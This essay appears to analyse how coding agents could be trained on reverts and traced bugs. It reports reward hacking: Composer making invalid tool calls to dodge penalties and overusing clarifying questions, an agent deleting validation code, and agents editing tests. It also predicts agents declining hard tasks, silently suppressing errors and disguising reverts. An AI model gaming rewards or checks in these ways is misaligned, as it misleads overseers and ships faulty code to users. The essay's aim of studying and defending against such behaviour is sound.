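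Filtering faulty changes out of the training data has little effect when they are rare. If 400 of 10,000 changes are faulty and the team can identify and remove 40 of them, the faulty share falls only from 4.0% to 3.6%. The agent sees slightly fewer faulty changes, but nothing teaches it to avoid making them.

### Replaying the failure as a new task

A team can also give the current agent the same task again and test for the fault. In version B, the team would restore the repository to its state just before day 0 and repeat the request for faster retries. A hidden test would then simulate a slow provider, as in the bisection example. An attempt would earn a reward only if the customer paid once and the retries were faster than before.

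Suppose the current agent makes eight attempts. If five charge the customer twice, training makes those five less likely and the other three more likely. If all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. Training therefore ignores a mistake the model no longer makes, which was the purpose of the importance ratio, without comparing the two versions' probabilities.

Part of the process is already routine. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from pull requests that fixed a reported problem. Its software separates the repair from the new tests, restores the code to its state before the repair, and keeps a test script only if it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A team could use a single failure to build both this kind of task, where the agent must repair a fault, and one like the payment task, where it must avoid creating one.

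*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a related method that automatically turns an agent's own failures into training tasks. When an agent fails to repair a bug, the system leaves the failed repair in the code, sets the result as a new task, and rewards a repair that passes all the tests. However, these failures come from simulated work.

Tests may also detect much of the harm that agents' code causes later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gave agents a series of changes to make in the same project. In 1,996 comparisons from later rounds, agents succeeded less often when building on their own earlier code than on the developers' code. The main reason was that the agents' earlier code already failed some tests, not that it was harder to maintain. However, the study measured success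 with tests, so it could have missed other kinds of harm.

The hardest part is often getting the old software to run. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), a tool that tries to reproduce real bugs automatically, recorded 521 unsuccessful runs with three language models. 83% of them failed only because of the environment, such as a missing dependency, a failed build or a full disk. Another 12% failed only because of the test, which might check the wrong behavior or time out. A company could avoid many of these failures by saving a snapshot of the environment with every merge.

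Even a test that runs may be unfair. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the request, or required a spelling mistake from the original solution. The payment test must therefore accept any solution that retries sooner and charges once, even if it looks nothing like the fix from day 60. The agent also must not see that fix. Before *LEGO-RL* (2026) removed the project history from its training tasks, agents read it in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases.

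A method from Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 could make replays more precise. The Indian Express reports that Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where the model could have done better, then trains the model to respond as it would have with the hint. For the payment edit, the hint might be "The provider may have accepted the first charge", placed just before the agent shortens the timeout. The correction would then apply mainly to that decision rather than to the whole record.

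### What 10,000 merged changes provide

If a team merged 10,000 changes, developers eventually reverted 1% of them, and 40% of those reverts were due to code quality, the team would have 40 usable negative examples. The 40% figure is between the one in five estimated for Sony and the two in three guessed for Android.

It would have fewer at first, because with a median delay of 30 days, as in the earlier example, only 20 of the 40 would be visible a month after the merge. If the team could establish the reason for 47% of reverts, as Shimagaki and colleagues did, it would recognize about nine of those 20. If it instead penalized all 50 reverts visible by then, it would include the other 11, but also 30 that had nothing to do with quality.

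| Method | What 40 known failures provide |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Fewer than two failures for each of 24 features like those of OpenHands |
| KTO | 40 bad examples, compared with about 82,000 negative replies in the Qwen Team's data |
| Filtering | Removal of 0.4% of the training data |
| Replay | At most 40 tasks, or 320 scored attempts at eight attempts per task |

At these rates, matching the Qwen Team's 82,000 negative replies would take about 20 million merged changes. Even the 331,720 changes that Meta's RADAR system had merged would provide only about 1,300 failures. Counting follow-up fixes would help more than collecting more reverts. At the 4.5% rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, 10,000 merges would lead to about 450 verified fixes within 30 days, although some of these may overlap with the reverts.

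Replay makes the best use of a small number of failures because the agent can attempt each task many times. But 320 attempts at 40 tasks teach less than attempts at 320 different tasks, and an agent that repeats the same tasks for too long may memorize the solutions. The team could write variants, such as one where the payment provider is slow during a refund or a subscription renewal, to teach the general rule that a payment without a reply may still have gone through. With only 40 failures, a programmer could check every test and variant by hand.

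## How could an agent avoid the penalty without writing better code?

Training on reverts and traced bugs rewards an agent for having fewer recorded failures. An agent can achieve that by writing better code, but coding agents trained on faster feedback have already found other ways.

### Cases from training so far

Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

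In a subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

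Other training systems also discard some attempts. *LEGO-RL* drops those that end in an infrastructure failure, 2.4% to 7.1% of the total depending on the software that ran the agent. Under Claude Code, most of these failures were timeouts, which an agent can cause by starting a command that never finishes. The paper doesn't list this among the ways its reward failed, but the rule leaves the same gap that Composer exploited. Some systems also ignore attempts that exceed a maximum length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a study in which ignoring them made outputs grow too quickly, and Cursor kept them in training.

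Leaving unexplained reverts out of training, as suggested earlier, has a similar weakness. An agent that writes its own revert messages could avoid the penalty by giving no reason, so the exemption should cover only reverts that people make.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at LinkedIn trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair failed builds. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the project built successfully afterward and 0 otherwise. The company's full system also used a language model to check that the change didn't reduce test coverage, but the simplified version used for reinforcement learning relied on occasional manual checks instead. Success on the test problems rose from 17% to 24% after 1,000 training steps and to 65% after 3,000, but the agent reached 65% by removing validation code. The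 researchers recommend stronger rewards, for example with language models as judges, but they did not report a run that tested this.

*LEGO-RL* also found agents editing test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloading the reference solution in 1.9%. Its developers responded by withholding the tests until grading, undoing any edits to them and blocking network access.

### Predictions for reverts and traced bugs

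The following behaviors are predictions, since all the cases above come from training on other signals.

An agent could decline hard tasks. A revert rate counts only merged changes, so a task the agent refuses or returns with a question can't raise the rate.

The agent could also write code that hides errors, because somebody has to notice a failure before they can revert the commit or trace the defect. If a function catches every error and reports success anyway, months may pass before anyone finds out that it doesn't work. *AIRA* (2026) describes AI-written code as already tending to suppress exceptions silently and return default values in place of errors. It presents this as a pattern that engineers notice, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 confirmed silent failures in code from agentic systems. Some of them lacked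 a necessary security step, and basic SZZ usually can't trace that kind of omission.

Hiding errors is especially effective when the training system penalizes only faults found within a fixed window. Suppose the window is 30 days and people normally find half of an agent's faults in that time. If quieter error handling delays discovery so that finding half takes 120 days, people find only 16% of the faults within the window. The agent then receives about two-thirds fewer penalties for the same number of faults.

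An agent might undo its own mistakes in commits with ordinary titles, which a detector that searches for revert messages would miss. The users still get working code, but the project loses the record of the mistake. If every merge earns a point, the faulty change and its repair together earn one point more than a correct change would have.

Spreading a change over many commits can lower its predicted risk, and it can also raise the agent's score when the system uses real outcomes. Suppose a merge adds one point, a revert subtracts ten, and a task has a 10% chance of ending in a revert. A single pull request that is certain to merge has an expected score of 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. If the agent splits the work into five pull requests and programmers revert only the faulty one, the expected score is 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. R-SZZ would have a similar effect because it traces each fix to only one commit.

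Finally, an agent could write code that is hard to remove. Once other parts of a program depend on a change, programmers will usually patch it instead of reverting it, and a system that counts only reverts would treat it as a success. Code can also become hard to remove without any training pressure. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of twenty requests from real repository histories and built later work on mistakes they had failed to notice. But side effects and overengineering were the most common reason for reverts in Oukay and colleagues' data, so programmers may also revert bulky code early.

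### When doing nothing scores as well as working

Suppose again that a merge earns one point and a revert costs ten. If the agent has a chance $m$ of getting a change merged, and programmers revert a share $\rho$ of its merged changes, the expected score for attempting a task is

$$V = m\,(1 - 10\rho)$$

With an 80% chance of merging and a 10% chance of a revert after that, $V$ is 0.8 × (1 − 1), or zero. Out of 100 attempts, 80 merge and earn 80 points, then eight reverts subtract 80. The agent would get the same score by declining every task. A higher chance of merging wouldn't help, because only the revert rate determines whether the score is positive.

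Tasks differ in difficulty, so the agent can do better than zero by choosing among them. In this invented example, the 300 hardest of 1,000 tasks lead to 200 merges and 56 reverts:

| | Agent attempts all 1,000 tasks | Agent declines the 300 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 800 | 600 |
| Reverted changes | 80 | 24 |
| Revert rate | 10% | 4% |
| Total score | 0 | +360 |

The agent's code for the other 700 tasks is the same, but its revert rate has fallen by more than half, and the company gets a quarter fewer merged changes.

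Undeserved penalties make this worse. A rough estimate for Sony is that only one revert in five indicated a fault. If the same were true here and the system penalized only those reverts, the expected score in the first example would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.64 per task. Penalizing every revert would teach the agent to avoid work that is well worth doing.

Sometimes a developer wants the model to hold back. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so Tab should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users probably accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). An agent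 that declines an assigned task, however, leaves the work undone.

Training can also go much further than the payoffs justify. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a rule that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A perfectly rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

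In the merge example, a reverted change ends with 1 − 10 = −9 points, so λ is 9 and a merged change needs at least a 90% chance of lasting.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy test questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. The penalties for hard questions had made it less likely to answer questions in general. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. The usual safeguard, an extra penalty for moving away from the original model, didn't prevent the collapse because its effect also faded as the probability of answering approached zero.

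In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 updates before the model recovered. Both models came from the same family and answered short questions, so a coding agent might behave differently. But a team can avoid the condition that led to the collapse by making sure the expected score for attempting any task is positive. If programmers revert 4% of merged changes and a merge earns one point, the penalty for a revert would have to be below 25 points.

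The training algorithm can also change the intended penalty. GRPO usually takes the difference between each reward and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. If only one attempt in a group submits a change and the others earn zero, only the sign of that attempt's reward matters after the division, not its size. Che and colleagues show that the threshold for submitting then becomes 50%, whatever penalty the developers chose. An agent that rarely submitted anything would learn to submit changes that have a 40% chance of being reverted.

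### Gaming without knowing the metric

Composer could have learned to avoid the penalty through training without understanding how to do so, though Jackson and colleagues write as if it understood. On a hard task, valid tool calls often led to failure and a negative reward. Training lowered their probability, which raised the probability of the alternatives, including broken calls, which the system never penalized. On an easy task, valid calls led to success and became more likely. Over many updates, the model would come to produce broken calls mainly on hard tasks. This would require some internal sign of difficulty, but no knowledge of Cursor's data filter.

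*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces any behavior that satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. Suppose an agent sometimes writes code that stops with an error when something goes wrong and sometimes code that continues silently, and 6% of its changes are faulty either way. If people find 60% of the faults that cause errors in time for the penalty to apply, but only 20% of the silent ones, the agent is penalized for 3.6% of its changes in the first style and 1.2% in the second. Training will favor the silent style even if the model has no concept of a revert.

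All five predicted behaviors could arise this way if the agent already does them occasionally. Declining tasks seems the most likely, because models already ask questions and refuse requests. Code that is hard to remove would probably take longer to emerge, since its advantage appears only after other programmers have built on it. Other tricks would be hard to learn without knowing the rule. For instance, an agent is unlikely to produce faults that happen to surface on day 31, but one that had read about a 30-day window could aim for that.

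A delay of weeks makes some ways of gaming the penalty slower to learn. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds of feedback a year, whereas a system that waited 30 days for each round's results before starting the next would get only 12. But the delay also slows the learning of good habits, and it doesn't slow all gaming. If a merge is rewarded immediately, training can spend weeks reinforcing code that wins approval but fails later, before the first penalty arrives. A reward model trained on old reverts would also remove the delay, so the agent could learn to exploit the model's errors within hours.

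The delay also makes most gaming harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users complain and so turn each attempt into a kind of bug report. But users can complain only about problems they see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. If the code seems fine for two months, the user is satisfied and the revert rate stays low. By the time the faults surface, the company may have released hundreds of versions of the agent with the same behavior.

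The training reward may not reveal the problem either. In Che and colleagues' experiments, average reward rose towards zero while the model stopped answering, so the reward curve looked like progress.

### Counting and pricing declined tasks

The first defense is to record every assigned task, including those that end with a question, a refusal or an abandoned attempt. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the revert rate improves from 10% to 4%, but the share of tasks that end in a merge falls from 80% to 60%. A team should compare these figures for tasks of similar difficulty, since harder tasks could also lower the share that end in a merge.

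The team could also deduct points when the agent declines a task. The agent loses 360 points in total when it attempts the 300 hardest tasks, so a deduction above 1.2 points per declined task would make declining them all worse than attempting them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites evidence that models' willingness to answer depends far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors, which suggests such a deduction could have a strong effect. But a fixed deduction would also discourage the agent from asking sensible questions about an ambiguous request.

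*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how other attempts at the same problem turn out. The reward is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. For coding, this would work best with replayed tasks, since agents usually attempt ordinary tasks only once.

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and states its confidence $c$ that the answer is right, and a separate rule decides later whether to use the answer. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

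$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and $\alpha$ must be greater than 1 so that better answers always earn more. If $\alpha$ were zero, a model that was right 30% of the time and reported this honestly would average 0.79. It could raise its average to 0.91 by being right only 10% of the time and reporting 10%. With $\alpha$ at 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11, so the better model scores higher.

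With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers passed the confidence threshold on 98% of its test questions and were 94% accurate. A coding agent could likewise write a change for every task and estimate its chance of lasting, and the team could then decide which changes to merge. But the team never learns whether the changes it holds back would have lasted. Unless it tests those changes in some other way, the agent could still avoid the penalty by reporting low confidence.

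### Making honest repair worthwhile

Suppose an agent discovers a fault in its own merged change. If it reverts the change openly, the simple rule costs it ten points. If it says nothing and there is a 40% chance that somebody else will find the fault and trace it, silence costs only four on average. To encourage an open repair, the cost $s$ of reporting the fault has to satisfy

$$0 < s < qL$$

where $q$ is the chance that somebody else would catch the fault and $L$ is the full penalty. Here $s$ could be two points. If reporting a fault earned points instead, an agent could profit by introducing faults and repairing them. For a fault with only a 5% chance of discovery, $s$ would have to be below half a point, so a team can't reward honesty about hidden faults reliably unless it also gets better at finding them.

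Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar trade-off. They trained two small code models to judge short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input that made the function fail. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was well below the reward for "correct", the models learned to call buggy functions correct. When it was three times the reward for "correct", they called about half of the correct functions buggy. When it was twice the reward for "correct", they judged correct functions about as well as before training.

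This suggests a team should require evidence for a self-reported fault, such as a test that fails before the repair and passes afterward, and keep the incentive moderate. Otherwise an agent might revert sound code. Honest repair also depends on the agent noticing its mistakes, and the agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code when asked to review it.

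### Hidden audits and conflicting signals

Random audits of merged changes that nobody has reverted can find faults that users haven't noticed. For the payment-retry function, an auditor could run the slow-provider test described earlier. Asking another agent to read the code would take less work than running it but, given the results on agents' reviews, would be less reliable.

The agent shouldn't know which changes the team will audit. The team should also keep some audit results out of the reward, because training on all of them could let the agent learn the audits' weaknesses. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used this kind of separation in an experiment, training models with an evaluator they could exploit and using a stricter one only for auditing. If the revert rate for merged code fell but the audited fault rate didn't, that would suggest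 the agent had learned to avoid reverts instead of faults.

By a standard calculation, a team would have to audit about 550 changes from each of two versions to detect a rise in the fault rate from 4% to 8%, assuming the auditors recognize every fault.

Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. If reverts miss 70% of faults and traced bugs independently miss 60%, together they miss 42%. But an agent that hides errors would make both signals worse, because both depend on somebody noticing a problem. The shop could run a nightly check that compares the provider's charges with its own orders, which would detect a double charge even if no customer complained.

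| Predicted behavior | Rule it exploits | Measurement that could still detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining hard tasks | Only merged changes can receive a penalty | Share of assigned tasks that end in a merge |
| Hiding errors | Somebody must notice the fault before the window closes | Production records and random audits |
| Undoing mistakes under an ordinary title | The detector searches for revert messages | Comparison of file contents over time |
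| Spreading a change over many commits | Each commit or pull request gets its own score | A single score for the whole task |
| Writing code that is costly to remove | Only reverts count as failures | Follow-up fixes and the time people spend on them |

Adding all of these signals to one reward would also add their false alarms and give the agent more rules to exploit. It is safer to train on one or two of the more accurate signals and use the others to monitor the agent, as Cursor did when it noticed that Composer was making fewer edits.
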